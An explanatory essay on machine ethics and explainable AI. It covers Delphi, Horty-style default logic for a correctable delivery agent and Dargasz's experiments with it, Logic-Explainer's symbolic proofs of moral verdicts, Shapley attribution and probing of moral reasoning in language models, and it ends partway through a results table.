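# Natural-language feedback and explainable AI in machine ethics

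## Why a machine that explains itself might be easier to make ethical

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act, and where possible reason, in morally acceptable ways. It concerns the machine's own conduct, such as whether a hospital robot may leave one patient to attend to another, or whether a chatbot should help someone write a cruel letter. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on such questions since about 2000, but they still disagree about where a machine's moral standards should come from and how anyone could tell whether the machine meets them.

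One proposal is to correct machines the way people correct each other. The machine states its reasons in ordinary language, a person says what is wrong with them, and the machine changes. The proposal draws on work in explainable AI and natural-language feedback. Explainable AI methods show people why an AI system produced a given output. Natural-language feedback explains in ordinary words what a system got wrong and why, instead of giving a score or a label.

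### Written rules, learned norms and explicit agents

Engineers who take the top-down approach write the moral rules in advance. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit the first working system of this kind to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, which designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. When the weapon's planning software proposed lethal force, the governor gathered evidence about the situation, put it into logical form and checked it against a list of prohibitions and obligations. The governor vetoed any proposal that violated a prohibition, and anyone who wanted the reason for a veto could look up the rule.

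Rules can fail in cases that their writers did not foresee. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. A robot that obeyed this law thoroughly might have to travel the world looking for harm to prevent, or block its owner's plans because they carry some risk. Rules can also conflict with each other. Someone who lies to spare a relative's feelings obeys a rule against hurting people but breaks one against lying, and a bare list of rules does not settle which matters more.

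The bottom-up approach uses a learning algorithm to find the pattern in people's judgements about particular cases. Nobody has to write the rule that separates a white lie from fraud, so there is no written rule to look up afterwards.

Moor's four kinds of agent do not match this division. An ethical impact agent, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, has ethical effects and nothing more. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out, does no moral reasoning, but its designers built the ethical consideration into it. An explicit ethical agent can identify morally relevant information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary adult, also has consciousness and free will. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, which he thought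 were an interesting but achievable goal.

Moor's readers disagree about whether an explicit agent must also be able to justify its choices. Dennis and Fisher take him to require it, while the summary in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* mentions justification only for full agents. Moor's own account fits Dennis and Fisher's reading better, because he would test an explicit agent's competence by asking it for justifications and comparing them with those of good human decision-makers. He preferred this to comparing the decisions themselves because people often disagree about which decision is right.

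### Delphi and the bare verdict

Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgements, shows how well bottom-up learning can work and what it leaves out. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues started from a language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) that already had some training in common-sense questions. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. For about 478,000 entries, Delphi has to accept or reject a moral statement. For the other 1.2 million or so, it has to class a situation as good, bad or a matter of discretion and add a short phrase such as "it's rude".

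John Rawls proposed a similar method in 1951 but never carried it out. He suggested that a philosopher could put many moral cases to many people, study their judgements, and discover the principles those judgements have in common.

Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time on Norm Bank cases it had not seen in training. GPT-4, the newest general-purpose model in the comparison but now an old one, reached 79.5%. These figures measure how well a model predicts the crowdworkers' verdicts, which may themselves be wrong. Small changes of context also shift Delphi's verdict much as they would shift a person's: killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong.

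A verdict is the system's judgement that an action is acceptable, wrong or required, and Delphi gives a critic little else. For eating with the left hand in India, Delphi returns "it is normal", although people there consider it unclean and offensive. The critic can see that the verdict is wrong but not why. The training data may not have recorded the custom, the data may have recorded it but the model gave it no weight, or the word "eating" may have determined the verdict regardless of the rest of the sentence. Each fault needs a different repair, and the critic cannot tell from the verdict which fault occurred.

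A critic can change the label, and Jiang and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took 78,131 queries that the public had typed into an online demonstration of Delphi, showed at least three annotators the system's answer to each one, and asked them to correct wrong answers. The team then trained an improved model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and the new labels. On 8,094 test statements about the human rights of different social groups, the share on which the model failed to affirm the right fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. So correcting labels works, but it took some 200,000 question-and-answer pairs and left about half of the errors in place. The team also built a version of Delphi that shows intermediate judgements for people to inspect, because they considered the plain neural model opaque.

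### What a sentence of criticism adds

Suppose the critic changes the label for eating with the left hand in India from "normal" to "rude". The new label fits the custom the critic has in mind, but it fits equally well with a rule against eating with the left hand anywhere, eating by hand in India, or using the left hand for anything in India. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so at best it halves the number of candidate rules. Picking one rule out of a thousand takes at least ten labels, on cases chosen for the purpose. A score from one to ten carries at most 3.3 bits, and it can show how bad the answer was without identifying what was bad about it.

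Now suppose the critic writes: "People in India regard the left hand as unclean, so eating with it offends the others at the table. Someone who eats alone, or who cannot use the right hand, does nothing wrong." The comment gives the relevant fact, the custom, and implies a principle, that one should not needlessly offend the people one eats with. It also gives two cases that the principle does not cover. The principle extends to other kinds of offense, such as keeping one's shoes on in a house where the hosts take theirs off, which labels about left hands would hardly suggest.

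A model may not be able to use everything the comment contains. It needs some working representation of custom and offence before such a comment can narrow anything down, and even then its later verdicts may change in ways the critic did not intend.

### Explaining, justifying and sounding right

The critic's comment also has to address the right reason. Suppose a man misses his sister's concert because he forgot the date, but tells her that he had a fever. He did have a fever that evening, and it would have justified staying at home, but it doesn't explain why he stayed. He stayed because he forgot, which doesn't justify his absence.

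An explanation is an account of why someone did something, and a justification is an account of why it was right to do it. The same case involves three kinds of reason. The operative reason is the factor that produced the result, here the forgotten date. The stated reason is the one he gives his sister. A normative reason is a fact that counts morally for or against an action, whether or not anyone acts on it, so a fever is a normative reason for missing a concert even when it is not why someone missed it. His account is plausible because it would convince a listener, but unfaithful because the stated reason does not match the operative one.

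A false explanation can lead to the wrong correction. Suppose a man forgets his sister's concert and tells her he had a fever. If she believes him, she will ask him to phone next time he is ill. He will agree, but he will miss the next concert too, because he needs a calendar to remember the date.

Moor's test for robots can fail in the same way. He asks for persuasive justifications, but a robot could give excellent ones that played no part in its decisions. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) raises this problem for decisions produced by machine learning. People could construct reasons for such a decision in hindsight, and these might not be the true ones. The paper leaves the solution to later research. *Building Bridges for Better Machines* (Speith, 2023) includes fidelity among the criteria for a good explanation,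 alongside comprehensibility and assessability.

### From reading a machine's reasons to training on them

Early arguments for explanation in machine ethics focused on letting people inspect a machine's reasoning. Dennis and Fisher argue that people should be able to understand how any machine reasons, so that they can predict its behaviour and diagnose its errors, and that this matters more where moral values are at stake. Drivers tolerate a satellite navigation system that picks a strange route without giving a reason, but they are less likely to accept a system that has violated their privacy and cannot explain why. Dennis and Fisher call a machine whose reasoning people can understand scrutable. People can gain that understanding from design documents that set out the machine's rules, explanations the machine gives after a decision, or recordings that investigators use to reconstruct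 what went wrong. The argument relies on a plausible assumption about what people would tolerate, which Dennis and Fisher do not test. They also do not propose that people respond to the explanations they read.

Baum and colleagues add another reason why good behaviour would not be enough. Their example is a care robot that serves three patients. Patients can call it but cannot say how urgent their need is, because they would be tempted to exaggerate. The robot therefore has to work from probabilities, and sooner or later it will fetch someone a glass of water while another patient needs resuscitation, even if its moral principles are impeccable. An onlooker who sees only the behaviour cannot tell an unlucky guess from a bad principle. Baum and colleagues conclude that when a machine has incomplete information, machine ethics alone cannot earn justified trust, and the machine must also be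 able to explain its actions and argue for them. They propose that it make decisions by weighing arguments, so that the same process also produces the explanation.

In *Machine Ethics*, Akrout and Steinbauer (2020) go further and want to build what they call a virtuous machine. Virtue ethics judges the character and intentions of the person who acts as well as the act, so a machine on this model has to make its intentions known. Akrout and Steinbauer object that existing methods produce explanations only after training has finished, so the explanations don't affect how the machine decides. They propose that the system first make decisions and generate an explanation for each, then go through a second round of training on a dataset that includes those explanations, so that it learns to decide partly by them. They compare this to a parent who tells a child "don't do that because you may hurt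 someone" rather than just "don't do that".

The comparison with a parent fits natural-language feedback better than it fits Akrout and Steinbauer's own design. The child gets a reason from someone who knows better, whereas the machine itself produces the explanations used in the second round of training. If those explanations are unfaithful or morally poor, the training will teach the machine to produce more like them. People are involved at a different point in the design. For example, after a self-driving car has acted badly, the police or an insurer could examine its explanation, and developers could then change the store of knowledge that the car uses in its reasoning. Akrout and Steinbauer report no experiment, so their paper leaves open whether a model trained this way would depend on its explanations or learn to do without them.

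### Speith's case for explanations

In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) gives a short argument for joining the two fields, and it is the most systematic one. He begins with the reasons for doing machine ethics. It might protect people from harm, make systems fairer by forcing designers to state their values, and make a superintelligent machine more likely to be benign. It might also improve human morality if people came to use machines for moral problems as they use pocket calculators for sums.

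Speith weighs this against two groups of risks. One is that machines may never be moral enough. They may lack the free will or consciousness that moral agency requires, people may hold them to a higher standard than they hold each other, and an adequate moral theory may be impossible to compute. Speith answers that machine ethics only has to make machines behave somewhat more desirably from a human point of view. He argues that companies will deploy the machines anyway, and that a slightly better machine is better than one with no moral constraints.

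The remaining risks are bad consequences of success. A machine with moral capacities might acquire rights that people would have to respect, or might impose one culture's values on another. Speith makes no claim that explanations help with either of these. He does make it for four others:

| Risk | The worry | What explanations would do, according to Speith |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptibility | A machine that represents moral considerations explicitly may be easier to corrupt | Help developers find the source of an error or corruption and fix it |
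| Bad moral performance | The system does its work less well and still falls short of human moral standards | Show where its moral capacities are defective |
| Responsibility gap | It becomes harder to say who answers for what the machine did | Make it easier to attribute responsibility |
| Lost human agency | The machine corrects people's moral mistakes, and their own competence declines | Give people back control, so that they remain responsible |

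He adds that explanations could make the public more willing to accept machine ethics, and that giving them may itself be an ethical duty.

Speith supports these claims with citations but no measurements, and some of them need more than an explanation. A developer can trace a moral defect only if the explanation is faithful, for the same reason that the sister needed to hear about the forgotten date. Controlling a machine requires a way to change it as well as a view of its reasons. Explanations could even reduce human agency, since people who receive a fluent reason with every verdict might defer to the machine more. A machine that accepts corrections in words could also be corrupted by a dishonest critic.

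### The steps of a correction

Suppose a care robot leaves a patient who needs resuscitation and goes to recharge its battery. To correct the robot in words, people have to complete several steps, and a failure at any of them can undo the others.

1. They get an explanation from the robot, for example that with an empty battery it could not have helped the other patients later.
2. They check that this reason is the one that operated. The robot may have failed to register the emergency at all.
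3. They judge the reason. It may be faithful, and even sensible as a piece of planning, and still be a poor reason to leave someone to die.
4. They give the correction in a form that the system can use, either as a text that the model rereads when it faces a new case or as further training that changes its parameters.
5. They test whether the correction has taken hold. The robot should now stay in other emergencies, including ones that look quite different, and should still go to recharge when a patient only wants a glass of water.
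6. They decide whose corrections count, because the doctor, the patient and the hospital's manager may each tell the robot something different.

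## Building a system whose moral reasons can be read and corrected

A machine that decides by explicit reasons would be the easiest to correct in words. People could read its reasons and change any they disagreed with. If engineers built it properly, its stated reasons would be the ones that produced its decisions, so nobody would have to guess whether its explanations were true.

### Weighing arguments

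In Baum and colleagues' plan for a hospital care robot, engineers give the robot a ranked list of moral principles, each naming the options that are permissible under some condition. If the robot had complete information, it would find the highest-ranked principles that apply, discard the options they forbid, and choose the most useful option left. Baum and colleagues call this a deontic filter ("deontic" means concerned with what one ought to do).

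However, the urgency of a patient's call is uncertain, so the robot builds a three-layer graph of arguments. The first layer has one argument for each pairing of a possible situation with a principle that applies in it. An argument's strength is the probability of the situation multiplied by the weight of the principle. The second layer adds up the strengths of the arguments for each option. The third layer adds each option's expected utility, which measures how well the option serves the robot's ordinary goals, and selects the option with the highest total.

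Suppose the robot's battery is low when a patient calls, and there is a 10% chance that he needs resuscitation and a 90% chance that he wants a glass of water. The principle of saving lives has a weight of 50, and the principle of recharging before trivial errands has a weight of 2. Answering the call gets a strength of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and recharging gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the two options have the same expected utility, the robot answers. If the chance of an emergency is 1%, answering gets 0.5 and recharging gets 1.98, so the robot recharges.

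The graph shows exactly why the robot left. It also shows that the robot will sometimes leave a dying patient, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out. They suggest a stricter filter for dangerous settings.

Correcting this robot is harder than understanding it. A nurse who thinks it should have answered even at 1% would have to raise the weight of saving lives from 50 to more than 198, and the new weight would affect every other decision that involves the principle. People seldom use numbers like these to criticise each other and are more likely to say that one reason matters more than another.

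### Horty's default logic

The philosopher John Horty developed a logic that works with rankings of this kind. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses it to control a delivery agent that people can correct.

The logic consists of default rules, written X → Y, which mean that X is a reason to do Y, though a stronger reason may override it. In the rule "Someone is drowning → rescue them", the fact that someone is drowning is the normative reason. If two default rules have incompatible conclusions, the agent can settle the conflict, whereas two ordinary logical implications would produce a contradiction because they allow no exceptions.

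A default theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of a set of facts W, a set of default rules D, and a priority order < on those rules, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ takes priority over δ. The order can be partial, so it may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

The agent has to decide which rules to act on. Horty calls any set of rules that it might accept a scenario, S. He then defines four properties that a rule δ can have in a scenario:

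- A rule is triggered if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, imply its premise: W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ).
- A rule is conflicted if the facts, together with those same conclusions, imply that its own conclusion is false: W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).
- A rule is defeated if some triggered rule δ′ has higher priority and its conclusion, together with the facts, rules out the conclusion of δ: δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).
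- A rule is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. An agent that accepts a proper scenario can check its choice and find no rule to add or remove. The agent's obligations are the conclusions of the rules in that scenario.

### The bridge

Baum and colleagues illustrate the logic with a grid in which a narrow bridge crosses the water between a northern and a southern shore. The agent has to carry a package from the northern shore to the southern one as fast as it can. It can move one square in any of the four directions, stay where it is, or pull someone out of an adjacent water square. People wander about the map and sometimes fall off the bridge. The agent also pushes a person into the water if it steps onto that person's square on the bridge. Anyone who stays in the water too long drowns.

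Two rules are enough for this world. If a person is on the bridge, the agent should wait. If a person is drowning, the agent should rescue them. When only one of these facts holds, one rule is triggered, and the agent has to follow it. When both facts hold and the agent can do both things, both rules are binding.

In the hard case, the agent can reach a drowning person only by crossing the occupied bridge. W then contains three facts: someone is on the bridge, someone is drowning, and the agent cannot both wait and rescue. The table gives the binding rules for each set of rules the agent might accept.

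| Rules accepted | Binding rules if neither has priority | Binding rules if rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait and rescue | Rescue |
| Wait | Wait | None |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Wait and rescue | None | None |

A scenario is proper under a ranking if its entry in the first column matches the entry in that ranking's column. If rescue has priority, only the third row matches, so the agent must rescue. If neither rule has priority, "wait" and "rescue" both match. In that case, Baum and colleagues say the agent ought to do one or the other, and they have it choose at random.

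The agent still has to choose moves that meet its obligation. Baum and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions earn the most. Here the agent is rewarded for delivering the package. They add a shield, a filter that removes forbidden moves before the agent chooses.

To build the shield, the agent needs a list of the move sequences that would fulfil each obligation. It takes the first move of every sequence and keeps only those that fit all its current obligations. Suppose the agent stands just north of the occupied bridge and has to wait. The shield removes the step south and leaves the other five options, and the agent picks whichever best serves its delivery. If it has to rescue instead, only the step south remains. The agent uses the same lists to find conflicts between obligations. When two obligations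 share no first move, it adds to W the fact that it cannot fulfil both.

### One correction, step by step

The agent starts with no rules, so at first it delivers its package even when people are drowning. It learns from a moral judge, which can be a person or a program. The judge gives feedback only when the agent breaks an obligation, and the feedback states the obligation and the reason for it.

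Suppose earlier corrections have taught the agent both rules but no ranking, and it now faces the hard case.

1. The agent finds two proper scenarios, "wait" and "rescue", and happens to choose "wait".
2. The shield removes the step south, and the agent stays where it is.
3. An observer tells it that it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning. In the agent's notation this is a pair: the obligation (rescue) and the reason (someone is drowning).
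4. The agent checks whether it has the rule "someone is drowning → rescue them". It would add the rule if it were missing, but the rule is already there.
5. The agent ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it acted on. Rescue now has priority over waiting.
6. The next time the same facts hold, "rescue" is the only proper scenario, and the agent steps south.

A single comment settles every later conflict between these two rules, wherever the people happen to be standing.

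However, the agent learns only from its mistakes. If it had chosen "rescue" by luck, the judge would have had nothing to report, and the agent would have chosen at random again the next time. After ten such conflicts, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the agent has guessed right every time and still has no ranking.

### Reasons the agent has and reasons there are

Baum and colleagues distinguish two ways an action can be justified. It is internally justified if the agent's reasons support it overall, and externally justified if the reasons that really exist support it overall, whether or not the agent has them.

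Suppose the agent has learned to wait for people on the bridge but has never learned to rescue anyone, so it waits while somebody drowns. Its action is internally justified, because the only reason it has supports waiting, but it isn't externally justified, at least if rescuing the drowning person matters more than waiting. Conversely, an agent with no moral rules might stop at the bridge because its delivery address is on the near shore, and so do the right thing without having any moral reason to.

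The shield can ensure only internal justification, because it makes the agent follow whatever rules the agent has. External justification depends on the judge. If the judge teaches the agent to put packages before people, the agent will follow that ranking as strictly as it would a better one, and its explanation will be just as accurate.

### What happened when Dargasz built the agent

Baum and colleagues ran no experiments. Dargasz (2025) built a version of the agent for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, and tested it on small maps, most of them seven squares by seven.

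Dargasz's agent treats two kinds of obligation differently. Rescuing someone is a goal, so when the agent derives that obligation, a neural network trained for rescues chooses every move. Not pushing anyone off the bridge is a constraint, so the agent can continue its delivery using a second network, while a shield blocks any move that a third network rates as too likely to push someone. The judge, a program with its own fixed rules, ranks rescuing above not pushing. Dargasz trained the three networks first and then let the judge correct the agent over 100 runs.

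The agent learned both rules and the ranking. In 1,000 test runs, it delivered the package every time. Someone ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent carried out a rescue in each. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times. It also detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 runs, so Dargasz concludes that it pushed people only when its ranking put the rescue first.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent with no rules, only rewards for deliveries and rescues and penalties for pushing. This agent also delivered every package and rescued someone in every run where someone was in the water, but it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the person in the water in time. It had also learned where people tended to fall in, and it waited there.

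The agent with readable reasons behaved worse on this map because the judge had taught it that rescue comes first, and it had no way to represent that a one-second delay was acceptable. But nobody can look up a reason in the rival agent and change it. If someone objected to one of its choices, Dargasz would have to alter the rewards and train it again.

The fixed ranking caused further problems when Dargasz introduced chance. She ran the agent through the hard case 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge and a 10% chance at each step that the swimmer would drown. The agent completed 761 rescues and pushed people off the bridge 456 times. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30% a step, it completed 413 rescues and still pushed people off 450 times. The agent followed the same rule because the morally relevant facts were the same. Dargasz defends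 the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know the odds, but she does not say when a change in the odds should change the ranking.

### Good rules, bad conduct

Some failures came from the trained networks rather than the rules. Dargasz's judge applied "do not push anyone" as a requirement to stay off the bridge while someone was on it. The network had only learned to avoid collisions, because she had penalised only collisions, so it walked onto the bridge and stopped just short of people. The judge also required the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network went to whoever was nearest. The judge kept sending corrections, but the agent ignored them because they only repeated rules it already had.

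A more serious failure occurred on a map with two bridges. Dargasz trained the agent with a person standing permanently on the left bridge, then moved the person to the right one. The agent still had its rule against pushing people, and anyone who inspected its rules would have approved of them. But the network that estimated danger had never been trained with a person on the right bridge. The agent took that bridge as usual, pushed people 438 times in 1,000 runs, and detected no conflict. After Dargasz retrained only the danger network, the agent pushed nobody but made only 586 deliveries, because it kept trying to use the blocked bridge. It delivered all 1,000 packages safely only after it also got a new delivery network.

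If a critic responded to the 438 collisions by telling the agent not to push people, it would achieve nothing, because the fault was in how the agent's networks recognise danger or choose a route. The agent's reasons explain which obligation it accepted, but not how those networks work.

Dividing the agent into parts did make it easier to repair. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in, the agent still went to the old spot and carried out only 99 rescues, although someone fell in during 396 of the 1,000 runs. A new rescue network fixed this without changes to the rules or the other two networks. The reward-based agent also got worse after the same change, with 61 rewarded rescues in 791 runs where someone was in the water. To fix it, Dargasz had to recalculate its rewards and retrain the whole agent.

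### Facts, actions and conflicting corrections

The agent can only use reasons that someone has prepared for it. In Baum and colleagues' design, every state of the world comes with labels such as "someone is drowning", and engineers also supply the types of action and the first moves that would fulfil them. If a bystander says, "Leave her alone, she's a strong swimmer and she's training," the agent could learn this as a rule that overrides the rule about rescue. But someone would first have to create a label for swimmers in training, work out how the agent can recognise them, and define "leave her alone" as a type of action, which in a real harbour would probably be most of the work.

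Someone also has to translate the bystander's sentence into an obligation and a reason for it. Baum and colleagues expect people to give feedback directly in later versions, since people find it natural to tell someone what they did wrong and why. For the first version they planned an automated judge, which Dargasz built. Her experiments therefore test whether the agent can recover rules from a program that already states them in the agent's vocabulary, not whether it can learn from people.

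People would also contradict each other, a problem that Baum and colleagues acknowledge but leave to later research. Suppose one person teaches the agent that rescue takes priority over waiting, and another later teaches it the opposite. The published update adds the second ranking without removing the first. Each rule then defeats the other, so the only proper scenario is the empty one. The agent derives no obligation and continues its delivery, although both people wanted it to do something else.

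Further corrections would not help. The update ranks the missed rule above the rules the agent accepted, but here the agent accepted none, so the ranking stays the same. Horty's definition of a priority order excludes such loops, but the update does not check for them.

A single, perfectly consistent judge could cause the same problem. Suppose the agent is carrying medicine that a whole hospital ward depends on and that must stay dry. It waits at the bridge and keeps the medicine dry. The judge says it should have rescued the swimmer, which it could have done without wetting the medicine. The update nevertheless ranks rescue above both rules the agent had followed. This is overgeneralisation, the application of a correction to cases it was not meant for. Later the agent soaks the medicine to rescue someone. The judge, who thinks the ward matters more, corrects it, and this correction creates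 a loop.

The agent chooses at random when its rules are unranked. Dargasz defends this as a way to avoid paralysis, citing the philosophers' donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. A random choice is reasonable when the reasons are equal, but the agent also chooses at random when one reason is much stronger and nobody has told it so yet. If someone asks why it waited, it can truthfully cite the person on the bridge, but it can't give a reason for preferring that person to the one in the water.

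### Proofs for a language model's verdicts

A language model could supply some of the vocabulary that engineers now write by hand, since it can already produce sentences about swimmers and medicine. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, a system that combines a language model with a logic program. Given a sentence about a morally unacceptable act, such as "I crushed the frog", the system has to identify which of six moral norms the act violates and explain why.

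The language model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. It drafts a list of facts, names a norm, and then translates the facts into a formal language. A separate program, the solver, tries to prove a violation from these facts and a set of rules the researchers wrote. One rule, for example, is that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. The solver works backwards from each possible violation and searches for facts that would establish it.

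If the solver reaches the norm the model named, Quan and colleagues count the explanation as valid. If the solver also used every fact, they count it as non-redundant. Otherwise, the system keeps the facts that appeared in the proof, prompts the model for the missing ones, and has it name a norm again based on the new list.

One of their examples is "I left from the prison without checking out". In its first draft, the model wrote that prisons are institutions of authority and that checking out keeps people safe, and it named the norm of authority. The solver found no proof, because no fact connected leaving with disobedience. In the next round, the model added that connection along with several irrelevant remarks, and the solver found a proof. The remarks were removed in a final round.

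Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easy statements and 145 hard ones. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

| | Easy statements | Hard statements |
|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% |
| Valid explanations, Logic-Explainer's first draft | 40.4% | 31.7% |
| Valid explanations, after three rounds | 65.1% | 55.2% |
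| Score for naming the right norm, first draft | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Score for naming the right norm, after three rounds | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| Score for naming the right norm, people | 85.1 | 83.4 |

The repairs also removed most of the padding. Among the valid explanations of easy statements, the share with unnecessary facts fell from 86.6% to 4.6%. But better proofs did not make the verdicts much better. On the hard statements, the share of valid explanations rose by 23.5 percentage points while the score for naming the right norm rose by 0.3 points. (The score, known as F1, combines missed violations and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100.)

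A valid proof can also rest on bad premises. The solver treats two terms as equivalent if their similarity in meaning is at least 0.5, where identical terms score 1. In the frog example, it matched "physical harm" with "pushing force" at 0.823 and with "compression" at 0.776. This gives the right result for someone who crushes a frog, but the same steps would also lead to the conclusion that a vet who puts a compression bandage on a frog violates the norm of care.

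Even a proof with true premises may not describe how the model reached its verdict, just as the man's fever would have excused him from his sister's concert but was not why he missed it. Logic-Explainer's solver checks whether the facts support the norm in the model's output, but it has no access to what happened inside the model to produce that output.

The repairs show this gap. When a proof fails, the system gives the model the norm it has already named and prompts it for facts that would complete the argument. In the prison example, the model had chosen authority before it produced the fact needed to derive it. When Quan and colleagues used the system to build a collection of 311 explained statements, they gave the model the correct norm in advance, as chosen by human annotators. Within four rounds, the model produced explanations that the solver accepted for 247 of the statements. These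 proofs cannot show how the model reached its verdict, because the annotators had supplied it.

Normally, the model outputs a norm again after each repair, with the new facts in its input, so the facts may influence its later verdicts. But if the model repeated its first answer regardless of the facts, the solver would accept the same proof.

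## Getting an explanation out of a neural network

Most systems in use today contain no rules that anyone could read. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in dozens of layers, and produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An activation is the list of numbers that represents what the network is processing at one point. If the model outputs that a lie is wrong, researchers have to extract the cause from these numbers, because nobody wrote it down.

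Researchers can measure which words of the input changed the model's answer, look for a moral concept in the activations, translate the activations into words, or ask the model to explain itself.

### Which words changed the score

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose a model gives actions a moral score, with negative numbers for wrong ones. It gives "lying to protect a friend" +0.1, and a critic who disapproves of all lies wants to know why the score isn't negative. She runs the model on each part separately:

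| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither phrase | 0 |
| "Lying" | −0.8 |
| "To protect a friend" | +0.6 |
| "Lying to protect a friend" | +0.1 |

The effect of "lying" depends on what she compares. On its own, the word lowers the score by 0.8. Next to "to protect a friend", it lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.1, which is only 0.5. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in 1953, when he asked how players who win a sum together should divide it. He averaged what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. With two phrases there are two orders:

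Share of "lying" = ½ × [(−0.8 − 0) + (0.1 − 0.6)] = −0.65

Share of "to protect a friend" = ½ × [(0.6 − 0) + (0.1 + 0.8)] = +0.75

The shares, called Shapley values, add up to the score of +0.1. For an input with n parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the score for an input that contains only the parts in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Twenty words have more than a million such combinations, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

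The critic learns that the friend raised the score slightly more than the lie lowered it. This kind of information can narrow down a fault. For example, Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal. A share near zero for "in India" would have shown that the country made almost no difference to that label, but not whether the training data lacked the custom or the model gave it no weight.

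The shares also leave out the principle. The two phrases score −0.8 and +0.6 separately, which adds up to −0.2, but they score +0.1 together. The extra 0.3 comes only from the combination, perhaps because the model treats a friend's safety as a partial excuse for lying. Shapley's method adds half of this 0.3 to each share, so the explanation doesn't show that it came from the combination.

Another model could give "lying" −0.65 and "to protect a friend" +0.75 and add them. It would produce the same score and the same shares for the whole sentence. In this model, a lie is equally bad whatever its purpose, and the good purpose counts separately in the action's favour. Someone who thinks that friendship never excuses a lie would object to the first set of scores but not to these, and she couldn't tell from the shares which model had produced them.

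Running the model on fragments creates another problem. "To protect a friend" isn't an action, so its score may reflect how the model handles incomplete sentences more than how it responds to questions about friendship.

### Looking for a moral concept

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents broken promises. They run the model on several thousand sentences, half of which describe a broken promise, and record the activation at one layer for each sentence. Then they find a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for broken promises and low for everything else. If the same weights also work on new sentences, the activations contain information about broken promises. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one might compute the concept from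 information that the model itself never combines.

A probe may find a concept in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a clerk could work out patients' star signs from the dates of birth in a hospital's records, but that doesn't mean doctors prescribe by star sign. To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. One way to do this is steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model is running.

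In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried both probes and steering on moral reasoning. They gave GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 400 scenarios from each of three collections. The model picks the better of two actions in Moral Stories, makes a yes-or-no judgement in ETHICS, and rates a situation on a five-point scale in Social Chemistry 101. Each model had to write four steps before its answer: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from several perspectives, and reach a judgement.

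Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points for each step among five moral theories. Kantian deontology is about duties, act utilitarianism about consequences, and virtue ethics about character. Contractualism is about principles nobody could reasonably reject, and contractarianism is about rules self-interested people would agree on.

The leading theory changed between one step and the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, depending on the model. Only 16.4% to 17.8% of the answers kept the same leading theory throughout. These switches may reflect small differences, because the leading theory typically got only about 35 of the 100 points, and a modest change in wording could put another one ahead.

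Huang and colleagues found that six OpenAI models gave worse answers to 100 scenarios when they had to stick to one theory. Using the four steps, the models agreed with the benchmark's answers 60.8% of the time when they were free to choose a theory and 53.4% of the time when one was imposed.

Huang and colleagues probed only Llama and Qwen, the only models in the study with publicly available parameters. They recorded the activation at the end of each written step and trained a probe at every layer to predict how the scoring model had divided its points among the five theories. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation (8,192 numbers), W has a row of weights for each theory, and b is a list of constants. Softmax turns the five results into shares that add up to 1.

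| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the probe worked best | 63 of 81 | 17 of 81 |
| Probe's error at that layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Error of a baseline that knows only the step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Layer with the largest estimated effect of steering | 6 | 1 |

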